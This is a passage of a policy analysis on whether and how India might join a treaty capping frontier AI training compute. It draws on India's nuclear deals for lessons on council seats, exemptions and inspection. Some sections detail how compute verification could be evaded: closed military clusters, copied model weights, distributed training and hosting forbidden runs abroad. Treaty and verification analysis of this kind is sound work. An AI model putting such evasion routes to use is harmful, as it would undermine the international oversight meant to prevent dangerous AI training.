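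The change of wording soon mattered, because the members began to tighten their rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In February 2009 India's foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, wrote to the State Department that a ban would depart from the 123 Agreement. The Hindu's *NSG all set to up-end India's clean waiver* reported that India objected mostly in private and with little effect. In 2011 the group restricted such sales to members of the NPT, which excluded India. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports* reported that the Obama administration insisted it still supported India's exemption. India lost little in practice, since American law already ruled out most of these sales. But its permanent safeguards were in force by then, and it had no vote to oppose the restriction.

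India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. The group decides by consensus, and all 48 members belong to the NPT (Hibbs 2016). China objects that India has not signed the treaty. It wants members to agree first on a general rule for non-signatories, and says any route open to India must also be open to Pakistan. New Zealand, Ireland and Austria also had doubts about admitting a country outside the NPT. The group's annual meetings in 2022 and 2023 ended without a decision (Batool 2023, *Player or pawn?*). In June 2026 Modi was still collecting statements of support, most recently from Slovakia (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*).

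China is the main obstacle but not the only one. Hibbs (2024) reported in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that, years after the two countries applied, several important suppliers still did not want to admit either, including some that backed India in principle. They had found India difficult to work with in the export-control groups it joined between 2016 and 2018. Members also suspect India's motives for joining because it was long hostile to the NSG. Members of an AI council could have similar worries about a country that opposed strict rules before it asked for a seat.

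The members also expected that India, once admitted, would veto Pakistan's application. To prevent this, Rafael Grossi, a former chairman of the group, drafted a proposal in 2016, NDTV reported. A new member from outside the NPT would agree not to block another applicant from outside the treaty. The members never adopted the proposal.

If India signed MIRI's draft AI agreement before applying for a seat on its Executive Council, China could use its veto there to keep India waiting, as it has at the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

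### What today's AI bodies can decide

None of the international AI bodies that exist today can impose a limit on anyone.

**The UN scientific panel.** In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three years. They write an annual report assessing existing research on AI's capabilities and risks. One member is Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (Deccan Herald's *IIT Madras professor among 40 experts nominated by UN chief*). Members serve in a personal capacity, so he does not represent India. States could still give the panel a role in a treaty, for example by asking it to validate the limits in Waslekar's proposed cap, which needs experts to do this.

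The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint them, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Uruguay, speaking for the group of developing countries that India belongs to, replied that those countries must have a fair part in shaping how the world governs AI.

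**The UN Global Dialogue** is open to all UN members, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, and is due to meet again in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions. The Indian policy adviser Subimal Bhattacharjee wrote in NDTV's *India's Opening* that it gives every nation "a seat but no gavel". Kirti Vardhan Singh was expressing an aspiration when he called it "a deciding forum" at the first session (Business Standard's *India calls for inclusive, responsible AI governance at UN Global Dialogue*).

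Bhattacharjee wants India to spend the months before the New York session building a negotiating bloc with Brazil, the African Union and South-East Asian countries. Such a bloc could set priorities, since in the roughly 1,500 submissions before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank help with skills and computing above safety. It would have less influence over a compute cap, because the United States rejects the forum's authority and has agreed to hold separate AI talks with China.

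The **network of government AI safety institutes** compares methods of testing advanced models and runs joint tests. Ten members founded it in November 2024 without India, which announced its own institute two months later. The network cannot license a model or stop a company from training one. But under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, such a network could order a developer to pause, which would give India much more reason to want its experts in it.

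India hosted an AI summit in February 2026, after Britain, South Korea and France had hosted theirs. The host can steer the agenda, and India used its turn to move the discussion from catastrophic risks towards access and present-day harms. But participants sign only what they all accept. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis criticised the New Delhi Declaration for not mentioning the UN panel or the Dialogue.

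When India joined Pax Silica in February, the US State Department said the two countries had agreed on a less regulatory approach to AI (Combs, 2026, *India joins Pax Silica as Trump insists 'nothing changes' in trade deal*). This was Washington's description, and Vaishnaw has since promised to consult on an AI law. Supporters of a strict cap might still wonder how India would vote on one.

### Possible seats in a binding agreement

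India would want the power to stop the other members from tightening the rules against it, but the agreement's supporters would want a body that can still act quickly.

| Seat | Could India stop a tightening? | Could the body act quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Founding place on a council that votes by majority | Only with allies | Yes |
| Regional or rotating seat | Only with allies, and not between terms | Yes |
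| Vote of all parties on thresholds | Only as part of a large minority | Less easily |
| Staff in the technical secretariat | No | Yes |
| Veto | Yes | Not reliably |

These two aims conflict because the most urgent decisions would probably be the ones that tighten the rules. If one member delayed a lower cap for two years, then at the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, developers working under the old cap could build models that would have taken nine times as much compute when the delay began.

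With a founding seat, India would avoid the kind of wait it has had at the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). It could ask for a seat by name, or for a rule that reserves seats for countries advanced in AI, as the IAEA's does for nuclear technology. The rule would be easier to defend to other countries, but it would need careful wording. The IAEA now groups South Asia with the Middle East. If an AI body did the same and judged countries by investment, a Gulf state could take the region's seat. Waslekar and colleagues estimate that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia will each invest $50–60 billion in AI between 2025 and 2030, compared with perhaps $20 billion in India for AI and other new technologies. India would do better with a separate South Asian region, as the IAEA had in 1957, or a test that counted skilled workers and users.

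Suppose the council had 35 members and needed a two-thirds majority to lower the cap. If everyone voted, India could block the change with eleven allies. India would have to find those allies for each vote, but no single country could stop the council from acting.

A **regional or rotating seat** offers less protection, because the council could lower the cap while India was off it. Elected members of the IAEA Board cannot immediately stand again for the same kind of seat. Elections are also unreliable. Mayhew describes an unwritten understanding from 1956 that Africa and the Middle East would have two elected seats on the first Board, but the region got only one in 1957. In 1961 the conference approved extra seats, partly for the region, but failed to elect the African candidate at the same session. The Board later let Ghana and Tunisia attend without a vote, which some members called "second-class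 membership". India, which called the 1961 result "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly", has reason to want any promise of a seat written into the treaty itself.

A **vote of all parties on thresholds** would suit India's language about inclusion but would dilute India's influence. In a treaty with 150 parties, India would need fifty others to block a two-thirds majority. The ozone treaty has a better version of this rule. Its parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already controls by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it. In practice, the parties have nearly always agreed by consensus.

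India joined the ozone treaty in 1992 on those terms, so it does not always insist on a veto of its own. It was willing to rely on other developing countries to resist an unfair change. That would be riskier with AI, because many of them have no companies that a cap would affect and might readily accept a lower cap in exchange for more aid.

**Staff in the secretariat** would give India knowledge but no control. Under the IAEA Statute, officials may not take instructions from any government, and the agency hires mainly for competence, though it also considers geographical spread. Under a similar rule, an Indian engineer who helped measure training runs could not delay a new cap on India's behalf. Indian inspectors would still make the system less foreign than one run by Americans and Chinese, and would give India people who understood how the limits worked. Other countries could easily grant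 these posts, so India should not accept them in place of a vote.

Only a veto would protect India completely, but other governments would have good reasons to refuse it. India used one against the test-ban treaty in 1996, and Brazil, Japan or the European Union could demand the same right. The council would then soon be as deadlocked as the Nuclear Suppliers Group is over India's application for membership.

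It might be enough for India to have a narrower right, under which no change could leave it with a lower limit than the United States or China unless it agreed. The council could otherwise lower the cap for everyone by a two-thirds vote. In an emergency, a smaller group could order a halt everywhere that would lapse after a few months unless the full council renewed it. This would answer India's objection to unequal rules without letting it block a lower cap for everyone. It would not protect India from a low cap that was formally equal but hurt it more because the leading countries had already trained larger models. India made a similar complaint about the test ban.

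### Whether Washington and Beijing should decide alone

Scher and colleagues argue for a small council because no agreement can work without the United States and China, which do most frontier development, and because each extra government whose consent is needed makes the rules harder to change. They expect nearly all other countries to follow those two countries' lead, and they accept that the council may later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI.

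Excluded states, however, have less reason to comply, and the United States and China need their compliance. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that an American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would last only a couple of years before another country caught up. Policing an unwilling country of India's size for decades would be far harder than inspecting a willing one. An Indian government that had helped set the cap could also defend it more easily at home. Waslekar and colleagues want India to move from "rule-taker to rule-maker", and Indian opponents could easily attack a treaty run by two other powers.

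India's record only partly supports this argument. Since 2008, India has kept its export controls in line with the NSG's rules without a vote on them, because it got fuel and trade in return. But those rules mainly govern what India sells. India has not let a body in which it has no vote limit its own strategic programmes. If the council's cap affected only companies far ahead of India's, New Delhi might accept consultation and a later chance of membership, as it did in 2008. A cap close to what Indian developers already use would be much harder to accept without a founding seat.

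## What could India keep exempt, and what inspection might it accept?

Even with a seat on the council, India would probably want to keep some of its computing closed to foreign inspectors. In 2006 it kept eight power reactors and all its military sites closed. No Indian official has said how an AI treaty might allow similar exemptions. The nuclear texts suggest what India would ask for, and the MIRI draft shows how much of that a strict treaty could grant.

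### An AI separation plan

India would start by listing its civilian data centres, with the number and type of chips in each. India had asked for the nuclear arrangement under which it adds sites by notifying the IAEA, according to a July 2008 IAEA paper published by Rediff. The IAEA's list of documents shows that India was still adding facilities in March 2014, five years after it signed. India would probably want a gradual schedule for data centres too, whereas Scher and colleagues allow 120 days.

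Under the MIRI draft, large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s would have to move into a manageable number of monitored sites. Indian universities and start-ups would still own their chips but use them remotely.

Inspectors would then visit the listed sites to count chips, install cameras and meters, and check the records of large training runs. India would want them to examine anything sensitive without taking it out of the country, which should be easy to agree on. The IAEA agreement already lets India insist on this for sensitive reactor designs, and the MIRI draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site.

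India would draw up a second list, of closed sites, which might include clusters run by defence laboratories and intelligence agencies. If India reused its 2006 criteria, it would add any civilian cluster inside a larger strategic site. The MIRI draft does not allow for such a list. Military sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, but inspectors would still have to confirm that nobody was training a prohibited model there. If they could not, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

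India would also insist on deciding how to classify new sites. That right was valuable with reactors because India builds its own, but India imports its high-end AI chips. If suppliers sold those chips only for civilian use, as they do with reactors, nearly every new chip would go to a civilian site. The closed sites could use only chips that India already owned, that a supplier knowingly sold for military use, or that India later learned to make.

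Inspection would also have to follow the chips. India cannot move safeguarded fuel to an unlisted plant until the IAEA confirms that it can inspect the fuel there. If a reprocessing plant mixes safeguarded fuel with other fuel and cannot measure them separately, safeguards apply to the whole batch. An AI treaty could copy both rules. Operators would need approval before moving chips. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice for such moves. A data centre that served both a bank and the army would be open to inspection whenever the two shared machines.

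### Why data centres are harder to separate than reactors

In 2006, whether India classed a reactor as civilian or military already depended on what the government meant to do with it, and reactors of the same design ended up on both the civilian and military lists. The journalist Pallava Bagla asked Anil Kakodkar, then head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, whether the strategic programme needed extra plutonium from civilian reactors. Kakodkar replied that it did, though "not from civilian reactors, but from power reactors", according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol and will safeguard two more nuclear power reactors* (2014).

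A label of this kind can work for a reactor, because it stays in one place and inspectors can measure its fuel. A data centre can process hospital queries in the afternoon and train a military model that night with no change to its hardware. The people directing the work may be in another city, so an officer at a closed site could use chips at an open one, and inspectors who only counted the chips would not detect this.

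Because several small sites can also work together, the MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections. It also restricts research into training methods that spread the work over many locations.

Models are even harder to confine to inspected sites. Under the nuclear agreement, safeguards extend to any plutonium India makes in a listed reactor. The AI equivalent would cover any model trained in a listed data centre. Removing plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying a model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces) leaves the original in place. Once the army had a copy at a closed site, outsiders could not tell whether the army was running the model or training it further.

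The danger from a closed site would depend on its size and on the cap. The table uses the same chip-speed assumptions as the earlier estimates for India's national pool. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily other countries could find a secret site of each size.

| H100s at the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁸ FLOP | Could others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
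| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years | 7,900 years | Difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 790 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 79 years | Probably |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years | Yes |

Under the MIRI cap, a site closed to inspectors could complete a prohibited training run in a month with 1,000 chips. The cap on further training of older models is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, and 100 chips could exceed it in a month. Under Waslekar's cap, India would need 18 years to exceed the limit even if it closed its whole national pool of chips to inspectors.

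The nuclear suppliers could accept a large uninspected sector. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that India's eight uninspected heavy-water reactors could make about 1,250 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium a year. That capacity added to the danger in South Asia, but inspecting the other reactors still served its purpose. A treaty against superintelligence has a stricter aim. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout "by anyone, anywhere, cannot be allowed to happen even once". If they are right, inspecting nine-tenths of India's chips would not make up for leaving the rest uninspected.

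### What each inspection method reveals

Inspectors can check a chip registry against the manufacturers' sales records to learn how many chips a country has and where they should be, but not how they are being used. Under the MIRI draft, a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, because an owner might otherwise report working chips as scrapped and move them elsewhere.

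India might find a registry revealing, because anyone who knew how many chips it had imported could subtract those at declared sites to estimate how many its armed forces had. India has never had to disclose its military plutonium stock in this way.

Location checks would confirm where a chip is. One method sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is near the computer that sent the message. This can usually show which country the chip is in, but not which building it is in or what it is computing.

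India may face location checks on imported AI chips even without a treaty. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled AI chips to include location verification and exporters to report suspected diversion. If it became law, Indian buyers would have to accept the checks as a condition of sale, and the information would go to the US government. India might prefer to send the information to an international agency in which it had a vote.

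Power meters show roughly how much computing a site is doing. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to about 7 megawatts before cooling. A meter cannot identify a model, but together with measurements of heat and network traffic it can help distinguish training from inference.

Chips exchange far more data when training a large model than when running one. Inspectors could therefore fit slower cables between groups of chips, so that the chips could still run existing models but could not train large ones. This method might suit a military site, because inspectors could check the cables without seeing the work done there.

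Site visits let inspectors match chips to the register and look for tampering. If India refused to let inspectors in, they could monitor the gate from outside. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored former missile factories for up to thirteen years. Without entering the plant, they could weigh vehicles large enough to hold a missile and x-ray some of them. Unlike a missile, though, an AI model can leave a site through a cable. Scher and colleagues think perimeter checks would give some clues but not enough assurance.

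Records of training runs reveal the most. The operator declares what each group of chips has been doing, and inspectors rerun part of the work to see whether the results match. This requires the code and data, which a company would regard as trade secrets and an army as military secrets. Belfield describes a less intrusive method in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

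Some of these methods are not ready. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop chips secure enough to be monitored remotely even if a government tries to cheat. They think engineers could then adapt existing chips in one or two more years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, or the chips would have to be switched off. India would therefore have to accept more under an agreement signed soon than under one signed in 2032, when an agency might be able to check the same chips from abroad.

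### What India has tolerated so far

India has accepted strict inspection at the nuclear sites it lists. The IAEA may make special inspections if a report looks suspicious or something unforeseen requires immediate action, and it may inspect the largest reactors without notice. Reprocessing plants must report every month, and under the agreement inspection of the largest ones is expected to be continuous. The MIRI draft would similarly place resident inspectors in data centres.

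India also obtained limits on inspectors, who may not operate equipment or direct staff. The IAEA must keep inspections to the minimum it needs, and it can publish little of what it learns without India's consent. India would probably ask for the same terms in an AI treaty, which could grant most of them without becoming less effective.

India has accepted much less inspection beyond those sites. The IAEA developed its Model Additional Protocol in the 1990s to learn more about what countries do outside the facilities they declare. India promised in 2005 to sign a protocol and brought one into force in July 2014. World Nuclear News' *India's Additional Protocol comes into force* (2014) reported that the process had stalled in Manmohan Singh's last years in office. Narendra Modi's government completed it about two months after taking power.

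India's protocol is very different from the model. The International Panel on Fissile Materials counted 30 reporting duties in the model and found only one new duty in India's protocol. India must report exports of uranium above 10 tonnes a year and of thorium above 20 tonnes to countries without nuclear weapons. India Environment Portal's *India more open to n-inspections* reports that Indian officials called the protocol "far less intrusive" than the model and said it had no bearing on sites used for weapons.

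The American ambassador to the IAEA, Gregory Schulte, had complained about the text in a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published. He reported that the draft was weaker than even the protocols of Russia and China, which were the weakest among the recognised nuclear powers. IAEA officials saw it as a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil. Brazil belongs to the NPT, so the officials evidently feared that a country inside the treaty would ask for India's terms.

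The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, was more positive. It called the inspections "intensive and intrusive" and welcomed them as a small, overdue first step. That description is fair for the listed reactors, but the protocol added almost nothing to the IAEA's ability to look for secret activity, and a compute cap would depend on that kind of ability.

India accepted short-notice inspections of any site on its territory under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but only while giving up the weapons altogether. In the nuclear agreements, it kept its weapons and refused such inspections. On this record, India lets inspectors search anywhere only when it has no programme to protect. If an AI treaty offered India a closed military sector, India would therefore be less likely to accept the searches needed to make that sector safe.

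India could reply that it asked only for what the five recognised nuclear powers had. Each of them negotiated its own protocol, and all five are far weaker than the IAEA's model protocol. If American and Chinese military data centres received light inspection under an AI treaty, India would expect inspection of its own to be at least as light.

### Four narrower exemptions

India could ask for a size threshold below which nobody inspects anything, instead of closing a whole sector to inspection. Its safeguards agreement already lets it exempt up to a kilogram of plutonium and 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The IAEA takes about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. The MIRI draft sets the equivalent threshold at sixteen H100s, which would spare Indian students and small laboratories any paperwork.

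Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach the MIRI cap. The same two-year margin would allow 1,600 chips under a cap of 10²⁶ and 160,000 under Waslekar's. The remaining risk is that someone connects many small clusters. Every country would claim this exemption, which is not a problem if the threshold is written to apply to everyone.

A time-limited allowance, like the later deadlines in the ozone treaty, would let India train above the cap for some years to catch up. Indian developers would gain experience and their own versions of models that American and Chinese companies already had. Anyone can download some of those models, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Indian models trained with up to that amount of compute and the methods of 2025 would add little to what the public can already use.

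The danger would grow as training methods improved, so the treaty would have to restrict India's catch-up runs to older techniques. The MIRI draft already lists approved techniques for all monitored training. Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and most other countries are also behind the frontier and could claim the same allowance. Several might ask to extend it when it expired.

India might care most about protected military use of existing models. The armed forces could run any model they already had at closed sites but could not train a larger one. They would keep their plans and data secret, and they might need less freedom to train than they expect. Under the MIRI draft, anyone may carry out a run of up to 10²² FLOP without permission. By the usual rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model of 30 billion parameters on about 55 billion further tokens:

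10²² ÷ (6 × 30 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁰ tokens.

Within that limit, an army could adapt a model to a very large collection of its own documents by running sixteen chips for about a week.

Outsiders would still need to know that a closed site was not being used for larger training runs. A limit on its number of chips, a power meter and slow cables would give some assurance without revealing what the models were doing. But existing models could become dangerous in use, for example by doing research that leads to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models of the time were not obviously capable enough for this. They warned that monitoring will become harder the further AI advances before a treaty begins, so this exemption would be riskier in 2030 than in 2025.

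The United States, China, Russia, Israel and Pakistan would all want to exempt military use. A treaty is more likely to include that exemption because Washington and Beijing would be asking for it themselves, and India would not have to seek special treatment.

The last possibility is a status exemption for named states, like the waiver that the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India in 2008. India would gain the most from this option, because it would get recognition and the right to train models that others could not, but other countries would be least willing to accept it. Pakistan asked for India's nuclear terms almost at once, and the worry about Brazil shows that countries other than rivals might make such demands too. Japan, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates could argue that their AI industries deserved the same status. A test based on technical ability would be easier to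 defend than a list of names, but more countries would pass it each year.

### A right to train above the cap

Allowing India a few large runs in return for inspection of everything else could leave the world safer than having India stay outside the treaty. If the treaty's supporters refuse every exemption and India stays out, they will have no inspectors in a country with tens of thousands of advanced chips and many skilled engineers. They could stop selling India new chips, but the existing ones would keep working. Supporters of the 2008 deal used a similar argument.

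Supporters of an exemption can also point out that Scher and colleagues set the MIRI cap below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, so a run slightly above it would not necessarily threaten anyone. Their draft allows larger supervised runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, provided the head of the technical body judges the work safe and neither the United States nor China vetoes it. In the related draft from If Anyone Builds It, such runs need a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council. If every member voted, India would need ten votes, and no single country could block the run.

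The case against such exemptions is that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The safety margin exists because of that uncertainty, and a country that used it up for commercial or military reasons would be imposing a risk on everyone else. The number of exempt programmes would also grow. Suppose each had a 1 per cent chance a year of producing a catastrophic system. Over ten years, one programme would carry a risk of about 10 per cent, and ten programmes would together carry a risk of about 63 per cent. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, but whatever the figure, the total risk rises with each country granted an exemption.

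The argument from the 2008 deal is also weaker for AI. Inspecting more reactors left less material available for bombs, even though other reactors stayed closed to inspectors. If one model could cause a global catastrophe, inspecting some data centres would offer no protection against an uninspected one.

A treaty meant to stop any single dangerous system could not let a member train above the cap unsupervised. It could allow supervised runs above the cap, provided that any member could apply for one and inspectors could stop it. But India would then have to give up the power it valued most in the nuclear deal, which was to decide alone which of its activities outsiders could see.

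A treaty with a more modest aim could let India exempt more. If it aimed to slow the few leading companies, and its cap were as high as Waslekar's, India could keep several thousand chips at closed military sites under a fixed ceiling. Inspectors would measure those sites' power use from outside and have full access to the large civilian centres. This is close to what India accepted for its reactors, except that India would also have to declare how many chips its closed sites held. It has never made a comparable declaration about its nuclear weapons programme.

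## Does India have the leverage it had in 2008, and who would make the offer?

The 2008 deal depended on three conditions that India lacks in AI. India already had the nuclear weapons that the rules were meant to prevent, an American president wanted an agreement, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) could grant an exception to its own ban. India has some leverage over an AI treaty, but it could use most of it only to weaken or delay one.

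### How India's position differs from 2005

By 2005 nuclear suppliers could no longer prevent an Indian bomb by refusing to trade, and could only choose whether to inspect more of India's reactors. A treaty on frontier AI, by contrast, would try to prevent systems that nobody has built yet, and India is not close to building them. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

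How much this weakens India depends on the level of the cap. At 10²⁴ FLOP, India's position would be similar to its position in 2005, because Socket AI has probably already trained a model with that much compute and the national pool could repeat the run in less than a day. Other countries would have to accept that capability or persuade India to give it up. At 10²⁸ FLOP, India could offer only to limit what it might build later.

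The American position has changed too. Bush wanted India as a counterweight to China and was ready to change the nuclear rules for it. The Trump administration also wants India on its side, but it opposes the kind of international rules from which India might seek an exception. Nolan reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and urged countries to build on American technology instead. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

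No group of AI suppliers could grant a waiver like the NSG's. The nearest equivalents are Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China launched WAICO in July 2026, and its membership has grown from 29 to 37. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* points out that Pax Silica rests on a non-binding political declaration.

Washington makes most decisions on advanced chip exports alone, and its policy changes quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited India to the equivalent of 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. The Trump administration withdrew it four months later, according to *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. The NSG's waiver has outlasted several changes of government in Washington, partly because the group acts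 by consensus. An AI exception for India granted only by the US would be much easier to reverse.

The Takshashila paper rejects the nuclear comparison. It argues that a model like Anthropic's Mythos does not change the balance of power between states, because other companies soon produce something similar. It concludes that India should treat AI as a general-purpose technology and secure access to it, rather than accept a system in which those who develop it first deny it to others. This argument is strong against a treaty that protects the leaders' advantage, but weaker against a cap that binds everyone, since the rapid spread of dangerous capabilities is one reason people want a cap.

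### What India could block, weaken or delay

India's market gives foreign companies a reason to care what India wants. Ashwini Vaishnaw expects more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India over two years, according to Nolan. Companies with that much at stake might press Washington to offer India better terms, which could delay a treaty. But India accounts for only about 6 per cent of the use of Anthropic's models, so an Indian boycott would not stop Anthropic from training new models. A boycott would also hurt the Indian IT firms that use them.

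India gets more leverage from being able to choose between American and Chinese technology. A former Indian ambassador to China wrote in The Indian Express' *In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities* that Chinese developers publish competitive models that anyone can adapt, and that Alibaba's Qwen alone has more than 150,000 derivatives. Washington wants its partners to avoid Chinese models. The Takshashila paper advises India to use American, Chinese and domestic models side by side and to resist any coalition that would restrict the release of open models. India could weaken such a coalition by staying out. Its threat to switch suppliers is less credible for government systems, since it already excludes the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. The threat would also be much weaker if Washington and Beijing agreed on a cap, because India could no longer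 bargain with one by threatening to turn to the other.

**Engineers.** Nearly all of the 25 largest companies that design chips but do not manufacture them have a design centre in India, according to the Takshashila paper. These foreign companies own most of what their Indian engineers create. India's own chip-design firms together earned an estimated less than 1.5 billion rupees (about $17 million) a year, according to a government scheme to support them. An Indian government could disrupt the foreign companies' work, but the companies would gradually move it elsewhere and Indians would lose their jobs.

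India's engineers would have little effect on a treaty that limited only the size of training runs, but they would matter more under one that also restricted research, as the MIRI draft does. Outsiders could hardly police research into chips and training methods in India without the government's help. If India stayed out and the research continued there, developers could do more with each permitted FLOP, which would make the cap on training runs less effective.

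India's data-centre capacity rose from 375 megawatts in 2020 to about 1,575 in 2026 and could reach nearly 8,000 by 2030, according to government figures in Mint's *Trump threatens ‘tremendous tax’ on US firms building data centres abroad*. Projects worth about $70 billion are under way, and investors have announced another $90 billion. Opposition to data centres in the United States makes foreign sites more attractive. Voters there favoured limits in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by 20 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

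But American companies could build in many other countries, so refusing them land would at most delay their expansion. Trump may also discourage them from building in India. On 20 November he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. Daly and Cooper reported in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries will* (2026) that he had not yet told his own officials about the plan. Only Congress can impose taxes, so the tax may never take effect. India's electricity supply is a more certain problem, and the Takshashila paper calls it a binding constraint on the country's computing ambitions.

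**Hosting forbidden training.** If India stayed outside a treaty, a developer who could not train a large model at home might do so in India. If a tenth of the 8,000 megawatts expected by 2030 powered H100s, at 1,400 watts each including cooling and other equipment, India would have about 570,000 of them. At 40 per cent of their full speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in five days and one of 10²⁸ in about 17 months.

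Companies already look for such gaps. Chinese developers have used foreign data centres to rent chips they could not legally import. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop this by requiring licences for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* names Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as countries the rule affects, but not India. A treaty's members could use the same method to cut off new chips to India, though the chips already there would keep working.

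Hosting forbidden training is the only leverage with which India could defeat a treaty outright, provided the treaty aims to prevent even one dangerous training run. It would be reckless, because India would lose its chip supply, the United States and China could punish any of their companies that took part, and a treaty like the MIRI draft would allow its members to attack the site. No Indian official has threatened to host such training, but a government's credible promise to prevent it would be valuable to other countries.

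**Influence among developing countries.** India has long spoken for developing countries at the UN, but China now competes for that role. The Standard reports that Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam have joined WAICO, while the former ambassador thinks India is unlikely to. The test ban suggests that India could not block a treaty by diplomacy alone. India's refusal could keep the ban from taking effect only because the negotiators had required India's ratification, a mistake that the drafters of an AI treaty can easily avoid. India could delay a text at the UN and persuade some governments to stay out, but the United States and China could put their own agreement into force without the UN.

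### Building capability first or bargaining early

C. Raja Mohan, an Indian foreign-policy scholar, thinks only countries with their own capability can shape international rules. He made the argument in a column for *The Indian Express* during the New Delhi summit, which a blog republished as *The Bhabha Blueprint* (2026). In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, where he argued for giving developing countries access to the technology. He was also building India's nuclear programme, with help from the United States, Canada, Britain and France. Raja Mohan wants India to follow the same course with AI by investing at home and working closely with the Americans.

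India lost that early position after Bhabha and Jawaharlal Nehru died in the mid-1960s. Raja Mohan writes that India then misread the geopolitics of nuclear technology, which contributed to its isolation by the mid-1970s. Its domestic nuclear programme stagnated. China and South Korea started civilian nuclear programmes much later but built competitive industries, and he says they now dominate reactor exports to developing countries.

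Capability did help India win its reserved seat at the IAEA in 1956. But India was more capable after its 1974 test and had less influence, because the test led nuclear suppliers to organise against it. Raja Mohan takes account of this by recommending foreign partnerships as well as domestic investment, so his argument is a poor reason for India to race towards the frontier alone.

India may also benefit from bargaining before the rules are fixed, even from a weak position. India did better at the IAEA, whose statute it helped to write, than at the NSG, whose members had settled their rules long before it applied. In the ozone talks, when the protocol was only three years old, India won a fund because other countries worried about how many CFCs it might later use. A country with little AI capability today but a large potential demand for computing could make a similar argument.

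Bargaining early does not always work. India called for an equal non-proliferation treaty in 1965, three years before the text was final, and still got one it would not sign. Raja Mohan (2026), in *Modi and Trump, in different ways, reshape global discourse on AI*, also doubts that there are any rules to bargain over yet, arguing that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia has made global rule-making "nearly impossible". He thinks latecomers to a technology can succeed if they act boldly, as Japan and South Korea did in electronics, but he is writing about industry, not treaties.

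India loses little by concentrating on its own capability while no negotiations are under way. Once they begin, waiting would weaken its position, because even a fivefold increase in its data-centre capacity might not raise its share of the world's computing power while the leaders are expanding too. India would do better to bargain at once, using the capacity it could plausibly have in a few years as leverage, as it did over CFCs.

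### An offer from the United States alone

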